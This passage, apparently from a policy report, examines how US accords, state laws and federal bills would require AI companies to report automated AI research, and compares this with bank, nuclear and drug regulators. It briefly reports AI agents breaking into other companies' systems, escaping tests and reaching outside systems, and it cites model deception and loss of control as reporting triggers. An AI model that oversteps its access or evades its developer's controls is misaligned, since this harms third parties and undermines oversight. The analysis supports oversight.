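Private lawsuits may put more pressure on companies than the accord does. OpenAI already faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in, and a court could order it to hand over internal records that it never gave the government. But lawsuits come after someone has been harmed, and a company that automates its research without disclosing it may not harm anyone for a long time.

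The first sign that the agreement is failing would be a company that names no auditor by 31 December or publishes a roadmap too vague to check. Later signs would be audits that are never completed and incidents that officials hear about from victims before the developer reports them.

### What a company must hand over today

On 5 December 2026, one of the six signatories could have thousands of agents doing research on a model it has not announced and, state law aside, owe the government no periodic filing. If the agents get into someone else's network and the company notices, it should report this at once under the October instruction. If it plans to release the model, it may offer the government early access. By the end of the month, it should have announced its roadmap for safety controls.

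Under the accord, a company can withhold when its researchers started using the model, the number of agents, their success rates, the share of computing power they use, the model's scores on tests of research skill, and its auditor's findings. If an agent tampers with a training run and nobody outside the company is harmed, the company will mostly decide for itself whether that counts as an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic could also stop publishing the figures they now release without breaching the accord.

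According to AiSeek, Anthropic acknowledged several similar incidents in its report on the night of 9 October but did not name every outside system its models had reached. The task force had told the company to be fully open with the public and the affected institutions.

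## Laws and bills that require reports on internal AI use

Legislation is the slowest way to get reports from AI companies, but it has produced the only periodic filing that American developers must now make about their internal use of AI. California has required one since January 2026, and New York's requirement starts on 1 January 2027. In both states the filing is a summary of catastrophic risk, and a company can write it without saying how much of its research is done by AI. Members of Congress wrote several bills in 2026 that would go further in some respect, but none has become law.

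### The first proposals

Early proposals were modest. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked Congress to set up a voluntary national hub where people could report AI failures, accidents and security breaches. They asked whether a company that found a dangerous new capability in its own model would tell the public, notify the government in confidence or quietly patch the model before release, as no rule specified which it should do.

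In October 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst and critic of heavy AI regulation, made four joint proposals in *Time*. Companies would disclose major new capabilities when they first observed them in a model, publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, publish their arguments for why a model is safe, and protect whistleblowers. The first proposal matters most for automated AI research because companies would have to disclose a capability when their own staff noticed it, which may be months before release. Kokotajlo and Ball disagreed about much else, which suggested that people who disagree about stricter rules could still support disclosure.

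According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, four measures recur in American state bills and in rules abroad: a safety framework, public disclosure of that framework, an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risk. All four concern severe harms from a model, and a company could comply with them without measuring how its research gets done. The same is true of most of the American bills. A 2025 Senate bill came a little closer. Under a passage reproduced on Congress.wiki, a federal testing programme would have reported to Congress on models' "automated AI development capabilities", but not on how companies were using those models.

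### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computational operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

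The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. The word "any" weakens the duty a little, since a company that made no new assessment could argue that it had nothing to summarise. California should have received about three rounds of summaries by now, but they are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how long they are.

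New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law. It covers companies above the same revenue threshold and requires the same kind of internal-use summary, which companies will send to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois passed a third law, SB 315, which adds independent audits.

Fist and colleagues note that the California and New York frameworks must cover internally deployed models, but that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. They also conclude that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its agents broke into other companies' systems. This is partly because the states define an incident by actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An agent that escapes a test and reads another company's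 files may cause no such harm.

### The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would have required companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks explaining how they decide whether to use a model internally and how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight. It would also have required CAISI, the government's AI testing body, to create a confidential channel for those companies to report on catastrophic risk from internal use.

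That part of the draft did not require companies to use the channel and set no reporting schedule, so CAISI might have built it and received nothing. The transparency section would also have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it, and the Cato Institute asked whether a regime that creates so much machinery and dismantles it so soon could last.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The bill has six sponsors, three from each party. It would require a large frontier developer to send a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks arising from internal use" of its models at least every three months, unless the company proposed another reasonable schedule and the department agreed. The wording is close to California's,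 but a company could not change the schedule on its own.

The public would learn less about internal use under the FRONTIER Act than under the June draft. The act still requires a company to publish how it decides whether to use a model internally, but no longer requires it to publish how it manages the risks of that use. A company must also publish a report on each new model, but only when it makes the model available to others, so a model used only inside the company never needs one.

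The bill also requires developers to report critical safety incidents and to say whether internal use was involved. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four reporting triggers do not require any harm. They are unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's July incident would probably have counted as a loss of control, but the bill does not define that phrase, so a company could argue that a smaller escape did not count.

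The size thresholds can exempt a company from some reporting even if it automates much of its research, because it may do so without selling anything. Suppose a start-up with no customers spent $3 billion over three years on models for its own researchers. It would fall below the revenue thresholds in California and New York. Under the FRONTIER Act it would have to report incidents but not file quarterly summaries, because a large developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue over three years as well as at least $1 billion in AI spending. Safe Superintelligence may be a real example. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as a $32 billion company with a website of about 320 words.

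According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, a clause aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) had already warned that the June draft could displace the same three laws. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal filings, so California would still have some information about the companies. But a state would very likely no longer be able to add figures on automated research to its own form.

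### Why a risk summary need not mention automation

The laws define the risk in a way that lets companies leave automated research out of an internal-use summary, even though it is one of the main things they use their best models for.

In the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have either given help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. California's definition is nearly the same.

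That list doesn't include doing AI research or faster progress, and the harms of faster progress, if they came, would probably build up over months and across several models. The definition also applies to models, while automation concerns how a company works, so someone could check every element of the definition without counting the company's agents.

A company could accurately report that it tested its internal models for help with weapons, for hacking and for attempts to escape, that researchers use them in isolated environments, and that it judges the risk to be very low, whether agents did 5% or 95% of its research. In 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, in the same months that Claude's share of the company's research was rising steeply. An accurate summary that summer could have reported the low risk without mentioning the rise.

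A careful company would probably mention its automated research anyway. Agents that write training code are an obvious way for a model to escape its developer's control, and it is hard to assess that risk well without describing how many agents there are and who checks them. The Under Secretary could also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and might use them to make companies define thresholds for automated research. But the bill's explicit power to demand "any additional information" covers incident reports, not the quarterly summaries. The Under Secretary may prescribe the format of the summaries, but a company could argue that this doesn't include the power to add new subjects.

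The most likely sign of failure would be quarterly summaries that hardly change while the companies' released models improve faster and faster.

### Two bills that name automated research

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House on 25 June. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Moran thought a standalone bill would have better prospects than the same idea inside a larger package. The Commerce Department would use capability or other thresholds to decide which models and developers pose significant risks. Those developers would have to report certain events and discoveries within days. The bill covers internal models because it does not require a model to be on the market.

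The discoveries a developer must report include evidence that a model "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. Of the 2026 bills, this one comes closest to making automated research itself a reason to file a report.

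The word "unprompted" weakens much of this. If it means that a model began doing AI research on its own initiative, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give their agents would not count, however many succeed. That would be strange, since almost all the automation that people worry about is deliberate. A looser reading, that the model worked without step-by-step guidance, would cover most of today's agents. Commerce would have to define the word in its regulations, and companies would have good reason to press for the stricter reading.

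Even on the loose reading, a company has to report only once that a model has shown the ability. It doesn't have to report each quarter how widely it uses the model or how much human review remains. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Secretary to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about the reports. This is one advantage over the Defense Production Act, whose confidentiality clause makes no exception for Congress.

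The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would bar federal evaluators from signing an agreement to test a frontier system before deployment unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped to build that system. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, announced the bill in late August, and the Office of Rep. George Whitesides calls it a direct response to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. The evaluators could ask for measures that the company already keeps, an estimate of how much of the AI's work no person reviewed, and the method behind the estimate. The test would also have to cover the system's ability to do AI research autonomously.

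Those are the right questions, and officials would learn more about actual use from this bill than from any of the others. However, MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reports that Harrigan's office described participation as voluntary and said the bill would create no new mandates for companies. The drafters seem to have expected that some companies would disclose nothing, since the bill requires officials to assess trends using the information "if any" that companies disclose.

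A voluntary scheme of this kind has two further problems. A company that regards its automation figures as a trade secret would have a reason to avoid government testing altogether, and because officials could not waive the clause, they might lose the test results as well as the figures. The agreements also concern evaluation before deployment, so, like the White House's early access, they could miss a model that a company keeps for its own researchers. However, companies that want a good relationship with the federal government have so far been willing to hand over models early, and adding a questionnaire to a process they already accept is a small step. If the bill did not work, officials would see fewer testing agreements, or companies would answer that they kept no such measures.

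### The Senate proposals and the end of the session

On 24 September, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford proposed an AI transparency bill. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). The commission's experience with deception cases prepares it better for checking published statements than for reviewing confidential quarterly figures, which someone with technical training has to read and question.

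Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, followed on 7 October with six principles. They include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Continuous testing would improve on a single check before release, because testers could follow a model's research skill as it developed. But it would not measure how much a company relies on the model.

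In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) responded for Cato that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it were a single statute that displaced state rules. Many sceptics of regulation will support a federal law only on that condition. Accepting it would give up a lot if the federal law copied California's summary requirement and barred states from strengthening it.

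The House bills were all at an early stage when trackers last recorded them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) showed the AI Incident Reporting Act referred to the same committee, and PolicyRisk lists the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as introduced. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced in the next one.

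### Whether the law should demand the figures

People who want more transparency disagree about whether the law should require AI companies to report how much of their research they have automated. Two Washington policy groups, the Institute for Progress and Americans for Responsible Innovation, take opposite sides.

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, want each company to publish, among other things, how often people review AI work, how the company divides computing power between experiments designed by AI and by humans, and how far its internal models are ahead of public ones. They call a company's automation activities a matter of "extraordinary public interest" and think worries about commercial secrecy and foreign rivals are manageable, but they "do not recommend legal mandates to disclose this information."

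They want Congress to require incident reports, whistleblower protection, transparency about risk management, and publication of the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave. They think the FRONTIER Act, the AI Incident Reporting Act and a 2025 whistleblower bill would cover most of this, and that only the behaviour documents need new legislation. For the figures, they rely on employees to press their leaders and on industry bodies to revive the open publication that AI companies practised until a few years ago.

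Fist and colleagues give no specific reason for not requiring companies to report the figures, but their general tests for early policy suggest some. They want rules that target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, that impose little burden if automation turns out to be harmless, and that create no apparatus likely to be misused. A duty to explain how a company controls dangerous models passes those tests more easily than a duty to count every agent. Also, nobody yet knows which measure of automation is best, and a measure written into law too early could remain in force after it stopped being informative.

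In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a mandatory programme of confidential filings solely for automated research, as part of a wider plan for federal AI regulation. It would apply to companies that have trained or begun training a model with 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. There is no revenue test, so a start-up with no customers would have to file if it met both thresholds.

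Companies would file a report every quarter and another soon after any material change, much as listed companies do with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Each report would focus on quantities that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work, with companies' own estimates as a supplement. It would also have to describe the state of human review. The government would publish combined reports, and public summaries would cover only safety, evaluation and oversight.

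ARI gives three reasons for treating automated research differently from other dangers:

- It can speed up all the others. If research accelerates enough, new weapons or hacking capabilities could arrive faster than officials can revise safety standards.
- People lose their view of the work as automation grows. It is easier to start measuring while staff still understand what the agents do.
- Experts disagree about whether automation will lead to runaway progress or stall. The evidence that could settle this sits inside companies that have every incentive to keep it private.

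The two groups' positions are closer than they look. Fist and colleagues are mainly concerned with public disclosure, and they accept that some sensitive information may be suitable only for the government. ARI wants nearly all of the figures kept from the public. Neither group's stated principles rule out a law that requires confidential filings on automation and lets companies decide what to publish, although Fist and colleagues' sentence against mandates is broad enough to apply to such a law.

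The Institute for Progress and ARI disagree mostly about whether companies will keep volunteering the information. Events since August slightly favour the Institute for Progress, because OpenAI and Anthropic published more about their own automation in the autumn than ever before. But their figures are not comparable, and the companies are most likely to stop publishing when the numbers become awkward, which is when officials would most want them. ARI's third reason is the strongest because it holds even if automation proves harmless. A government that wants to know whether research is speeding up needs the same measure from every company over several years, and companies have not supplied one voluntarily.

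The Institute for Progress has the stronger argument about who gets to use the data. Independent researchers could test published figures, build forecasts on them and find mistakes. Confidential filings help only if the receiving body has people who can understand them, and Fist and colleagues say that the government lacks the institutions to keep up. ARI's programme could fail because nobody reads the reports it collects. Signs of this would be few follow-up questions to companies and combined reports that came out late or contained little information.

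ARI calls the three parts of its plan (safety standards, government examination and transparency) inseparable, but this seems overstated for the quarterly filings. Officials need some power to examine a company whose numbers look wrong, but they could learn a lot from the filings without the power to set binding safety standards. Congress could still require the filings if it cannot agree on the standards.

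### The regulatory-capture objection

Regulatory capture happens when companies steer their regulator for their own benefit. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, saying it was spreading fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 a month earlier. The leading developers have kept asking for legislation, and ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for a federal law. Fist and colleagues similarly give the concentration of power in a few companies as an example of how a new regulatory apparatus could go wrong.

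The objection that incumbents like rules because they can afford to comply and newcomers cannot is weak for reporting laws. A company owes a quarterly summary under the FRONTIER Act only if it has at least $1 billion in AI spending, so it can afford to prepare one. BIS expected even its own, more demanding quarterly reports to take little work.

The more serious danger is that the companies shape what gets reported. They understand their own research far better than officials do, so officials would have to ask them which measures make sense, and the companies could sincerely recommend the ones that make them look careful. For example, a developer might suggest reporting the share of agent-written code that "passes review", even though the reviewer is usually another agent.

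The FRONTIER Act also lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds that decide which models and companies it covers. Critics of regulatory capture should dislike this, because an official under pressure could shrink the law's coverage, but extending it to smaller training runs found to be dangerous would require Congress to act. This matters because training methods improve, and a model trained with less than 10^26 operations may eventually match today's best. ARI wants the regulator to adjust the threshold as computing power becomes a worse guide to capability, and eventually to define covered models by what they can do.

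If only one office reads the filings, nobody outside can tell whether it has been captured by the companies and stopped asking hard questions. ARI would limit staff moves between the government and the companies they examine, and would rotate examination teams. The law would expire after nine years, and before then the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review each function. However, an expiry date also gives the companies a new chance to weaken the rules every time Congress must renew them.

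When agreements take the place of legislation, companies negotiate their own terms in private. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards under the White House's voluntary review of new models (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A company with good access to officials has more to gain from that arrangement than from a published statute. The FRONTIER Act would partly fix this. According to Trahan's office, its emergency-order procedure would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a model, including one in internal use, because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

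### Securities law, and the routes compared

Under existing securities law, a publicly traded AI developer might have to tell investors if AI agents substantially changed its costs or prospects. Public companies must file quarterly reports with the SEC and disclose certain major events within days. The SEC and shareholders can both sue over misleading statements.

But the test for disclosure is whether the information would matter to an investor. A company could report that agents had cut its research costs by a third and leave out that people no longer review most of its code, unless the lack of review was a serious financial risk. A conglomerate such as Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, could reasonably decide that automation in one research division is too small to mention. Companies with no public investors mostly file nothing. Competitors can read anything disclosed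 this way, so lawyers keep it short.

| Legal route | Speed | Reach | Durability | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing powers (Defense Production Act surveys) | Fast. BIS sent its first AI survey within three months of the President's order. | Any developer with a US presence, on questions that officials can tie to national defence. | Weak. A new President can stop the surveys, and the Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. | Fairly strong. Officials can issue subpoenas and go to court, but fines are small. |
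| Agreement with the White House | Fastest to sign. The December deadlines still produce no filings. | Six signatories. No figures on automated research. | Weak. Either side can walk away. | Very weak. No stated penalty. |
| State law | Moderate. California's law took about a year from introduction to taking effect. | Developers with over $500 million in revenue. Catastrophic-risk summaries only. | Good, until Congress overrides it. | Fairly strong. States can seek fines in court. |
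| Federal law | Slow. Two years of proposals have produced no statute. | Potentially the widest, and the only route that could require the same figures from every large developer. The FRONTIER Act would exempt companies with little revenue from quarterly summaries. | Strongest, unless it has an expiry date. The June draft's transparency rules would have lasted three years. | Strongest, with fines, court orders and, in some proposals, government examiners. |
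| Securities disclosure | Already in force. | Companies with public investors, on matters important to those investors. | Strong. The core statutes date from the 1930s. | Strong for false or misleading statements, weak for safety facts that investors would ignore. |

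## How bank, nuclear and drug regulators handle confidential reports

Banks, nuclear plants and drug companies send American regulators information they would rather keep private, and proposals for AI companies to report on automated research often borrow from those systems. ARI, which proposed the confidential quarterly filings, also wants a federal oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites healthcare, finance and aviation as industries with long-standing reporting practices. The bank, nuclear and drug regulators have each had a serious failure that AI rules could repeat.

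### Banks: public figures and secret ratings

Every federally insured bank files a call report each quarter, normally within 30 days of the quarter's end. The report lists the bank's loans, securities, deposits, income and losses on a standard form, and senior officers must sign it. The banking agencies publish almost all of it under the bank's name. The name "call report" comes from an 1869 law that let the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, pick a past date and call for figures as of that day, so banks could not adjust their books beforehand.

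Bank examiners' assessments are confidential. Most banks get a full examination every 12 to 18 months, while teams of examiners work on the largest all year, some on site. In March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed, examiners were rating banks from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can find cash when it needs it) and sensitivity to market movements. They also gave each bank a list of problems to fix.

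Under the Federal Reserve's rules, these ratings and findings are "confidential supervisory information" and belong to the Federal Reserve. A bank can show them to its own directors and staff and, under some conditions, to its outside lawyers and auditors. It can't show them to investors, depositors or the press, so it can't advertise even a top rating. Regulators keep this information secret because a bad rating could start a run, and because bankers talk more freely to examiners when the examiners' notes won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Hackers have still read examiners' emails at the Comptroller's office, in a breach disclosed in 2025.

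The largest banks also report their liquidity every business day. They list the cash they expect to receive and pay out, sorted by date, and send the figures within two business days. Only the agencies see them. Under the 2023 rules, large banks with simpler businesses filed the same report monthly.

Silicon Valley Bank was one of the monthly filers. Its public accounts for the end of 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds that it planned to hold to maturity, against about $16 billion of equity. Its examiners knew a good deal more than the accounts showed. According to the Federal Reserve's review, published in April 2023, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing some of them, but never delivered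 it. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

So officials had the information but were too slow to use it. The secrecy rule made this worse, because investors and large depositors might have pressed the managers harder if they had known about the 31 findings. Faster reporting would not have helped much at the end, because a daily report on the withdrawals of Thursday 9 March would have been due on Monday 13 March, three days after the bank closed.

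The public half of the system did better, though late. On 13 March the economists Jiang, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru released *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, which used public call reports to estimate losses at more than 4,800 banks. They put the total at about $2 trillion and found that roughly one bank in ten had larger unrecognised losses, relative to its assets, than Silicon Valley Bank. But Silicon Valley Bank depended unusually heavily on deposits too large for federal insurance to cover. Anyone could have done much of this work months earlier, without permission.

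The ownership rule is the most interesting part for an AI regulator to borrow. Anthropic could redact METR's report on its research, whereas a bank has no such right over what an examiner writes for the Federal Reserve. But the ban on banks disclosing these reports themselves makes less sense for AI, because a finding that a developer's agents get too little review can't cause a run, as bad news about a bank can. I can't think of a good reason for a regulator to stop an AI company from publishing a critical finding about itself, unless the finding described a weakness that an attacker could use.

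### Nuclear plants: a phone call, then a full account

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's 90 or so power reactors and keeps resident inspectors at the plants. When something goes wrong, the operator has to phone the NRC's operations centre. The eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the government's online text of the rule, has three deadlines for the call:

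- **One hour** if the operator declares an emergency, or knowingly departs from its technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its licence.
- **Four hours** if those limits force it to begin a shutdown, if the protection system trips a running reactor, or if emergency cooling water enters the reactor, or should have. Planning a news release about an event that affects health, safety or the environment also starts this clock.
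- **Eight hours** for a serious weakening of a main safety barrier, a fault that could have stopped the plant from shutting down or cooling safely, or a major loss of communications, among other things.

The first call can be incomplete. While the event lasts, the operator must immediately report any worsening, the results of its own assessments, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". If the NRC asks, the operator must also keep a line open to the agency. A company in trouble naturally wants to wait until it has an explanation, but the rule doesn't allow that. AI companies would be tempted to wait too, since nobody may know for weeks why an agent did something strange.

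A written report comes later, within 60 days of the event's discovery, under the eCFR's *Licensee event report system*. It must be clear enough for a knowledgeable reader who has never seen the plant. The operator must give the sequence and times of events, the cause of each failure if known, how it was discovered, and what the operator will do to prevent a repeat. The report must also describe which backup equipment was available, list earlier similar events at the plant, and name a person the NRC can phone. The rule still applies to events discovered up to three years after they happened. A similar rule would have covered the visa applications from Anthropic's test model, which the company missed for months.

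Hardly any of these triggers require an injury. A fault counts if it "could have prevented" a safety system from doing its job. By contrast, California and New York mostly define AI incidents by actual harm. Kolt and colleagues found the same limit in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports that doesn't track near misses. The NRC limits the number of reports by exempting the failure of a single component if redundant equipment in the same system was available and could have done the job.

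The NRC publishes both the phone notices and the written reports by default. A company that wants a passage withheld must identify it and explain in a sworn statement why it is a trade secret or otherwise protected, and the NRC decides whether to withhold it. The NRC also withholds sensitive security information.

The reporting system worked well after an unusual electrical fault at the Byron plant in Illinois. On 30 January 2012, an insulator broke in the yard where the plant takes power from the grid, and one of the three phases of that supply failed. The plant's protective equipment didn't detect the problem, so safety equipment stayed connected to the faulty supply until operators worked out what had happened. Byron's report revealed a flaw that other plants had no reason to look for. The NRC warned other operators within about a month. In July it required every operating plant to explain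 whether its own design had the same weakness, and many did.

Reporting failed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in reactor vessel lids and asked operators what their inspections had found. The operator of Davis-Besse gave misleading answers about how thoroughly it had inspected the lid, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002 instead of insisting on a shutdown by the end of December. In March workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel, leaving about a centimetre of stainless lining to hold the pressure. The company later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case and accepted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Resident inspectors and detailed forms didn't prevent this because the NRC relied on the company's word about the condition of a lid that its own staff had not inspected.

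### The nuclear industry's attempt to shorten the list

In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to abolish all non-emergency notices. Of the 16 public comments, 11 came from the institute and reactor operators and supported the request. Only two opposed it outright.

The NRC proposed to drop only notices that are unimportant to safety, need no prompt action or duplicate information it can get by other means. Its *50.72 Proposed Rule* would have kept calls about forced shutdowns and reactor trips, and eliminated those about planned news releases and faults that could have disabled a safety function. In September 2026 the agency proposed a broader overhaul that would also change nonemergency notices and reduce routine reporting (Hale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). It plans to publish the final version on 31 March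 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

The industry's case for fewer immediate notices has some merit. The NRC gives two purposes for these notices: it may have to act at once to protect the public, or it may need accurate information to answer public concern. A notice that serves neither purpose is unnecessary, and the agency was already cutting notices of little safety significance in its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000). But the NRC can do without some notices because its inspectors are at the plant and will hear about the fault anyway. Nobody from the government works inside an AI company in that way. If AI companies cite the nuclear reforms as a reason for a short list of reporting triggers, officials should ask what would replace the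 missing notices.

### Private candour among nuclear operators

Electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, visit each plant about every two years, grade it, and report the results privately to the company's chief executive. A poor grade can raise the plant's insurance premiums. INPO also circulates lessons from accidents and near misses to its members.

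INPO shares some of this with the NRC on condition that the NRC keep it secret. In 1992, in Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC, a federal appeals court let the agency withhold INPO reports from a group that had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The court reasoned that commercial information a company volunteers should be protected if the company wouldn't normally make it public. The ruling gave companies that volunteer information a stronger claim to secrecy than companies legally required to provide it.

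Private criticism doesn't always work. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The political scientist Joseph Rees writes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO had pressed the plant's owner to improve for some time without much effect. After the shutdown INPO's criticism carried more weight, and the owner's top management changed. INPO's frank criticism seems to have been effective only when backed by the threat of NRC action.

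Kolt and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, in which only developers that contribute safety information receive it from the others. Companies would share risks, incidents and safeguards with one another and with independent experts, while details of how they build models would go only to the government. The incentive is sensible, but it was easier for electricity companies to be frank. Most of them sold power in separate territories, and an accident at one plant could close every plant. AI companies also suffer from each other's accidents, as the calls for regulation after the Hugging Face break-in suggest, but they compete for the same customers and researchers. A report that explains how a research agent escaped its controls may also reveal how the company organises its research. I expect AI companies to share attack methods and broken safeguards quite readily, but to share very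 little about success rates.

### Drug trials: reporting what nobody expected

A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States first submits an investigational new drug application (IND) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA can stop a trial before it starts or at any point afterwards. The company, which the rules call the sponsor, must report safety problems as they arise.

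The eCFR's *IND safety reporting* sets two deadlines that start at different moments. A sponsor must report a potential serious risk within 15 calendar days of determining that the information qualifies. It must report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused within seven days of first receiving the information. The seven-day deadline is much harder to delay, because a sponsor can't gain time by taking longer to decide. For the 15-day reports, the FDA relies on the sponsor's separate duty to review all safety information promptly.

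A harmful event in a patient needs a fast report only if it meets three criteria, according to *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances* by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff. The event must be serious and unexpected, and there must be evidence suggesting that the drug caused it. The sponsor of a trial writes its doctors a brochure describing the drug's known effects. An event is unexpected if the brochure doesn't list it, or if it is worse or more specific than the brochure describes. For example, if the brochure mentions raised liver enzymes and a patient's liver tissue starts to die, the event is unexpected, and the sponsor must report it if it meets the other two criteria.

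If the brochure mentions an effect only because similar drugs cause it, the effect still counts as unexpected until someone has seen it with this drug. A sponsor therefore can't avoid reports by filling the brochure with warnings. Sponsors must also report an important rise in the rate of a known serious reaction, and worrying findings from animal tests or other companies' studies.

Sponsors send the reports to every doctor testing the drug as well as to the FDA, so the people who can protect patients hear quickly. Sponsors must also compare each case with earlier similar ones. If the FDA asks for more data, the sponsor has 15 days to send it. Under the rule, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused harm, and the sponsor may deny that it did.

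Sponsors also send a progress report each year within 60 days of the anniversary of the application taking effect, according to FDA's *IND Application Reporting*. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Application Annual Reporting* (2022) proposed replacing this report with a yearly safety update.

Drug companies get strong secrecy in return. The FDA generally won't confirm that an investigational new drug application exists unless the sponsor has made it public, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets from applications. For years the agency also kept its letters rejecting new drugs private, but it began publishing them in 2025. Many trials appear in a public registry, so outsiders can often see that a study exists without seeing the drug's chemistry.

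The trials of AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine are a good example of the system working. In September 2020 a British volunteer developed a serious neurological illness, and within days the company paused its trials worldwide, including one that had just begun in the United States. The FDA kept the American trial on hold until 23 October, when it let injections resume after reviewing safety data from the company's studies in several countries.

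The same system has also overwhelmed its readers with reports. Jarow and colleagues, most of them FDA staff, found in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016) that the agency's cancer-drug office had been receiving more than 17,000 urgent reports a year. They checked a random sample of 160 and judged only 22 (14%) informative. Companies sent nearly everything because they could get into trouble for leaving out a case but not for including an unnecessary one. Cancer patients are often seriously ill anyway, so a single case is weak evidence about the drug. This is why the rule now has sponsors compare how often an event happens with and without the drug before they report the kinds of event that the disease itself can cause.

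### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These regulators can inspect companies directly. Bank examiners read loan files, NRC inspectors walk around the plant, and FDA inspectors visit trial sites and check records against what the sponsor submitted. Federal officials have no comparable routine access to AI companies, although the Defense Production Act would allow some inspections while it remains in force. ARI makes a good case for having people on site as well as testing models. Tests can show that a company did nothing after a model crossed a danger threshold, but an examination can also reveal that the company never ran the tests. Without examiners, a false answer like the one from Davis-Besse might go uncorrected for years.

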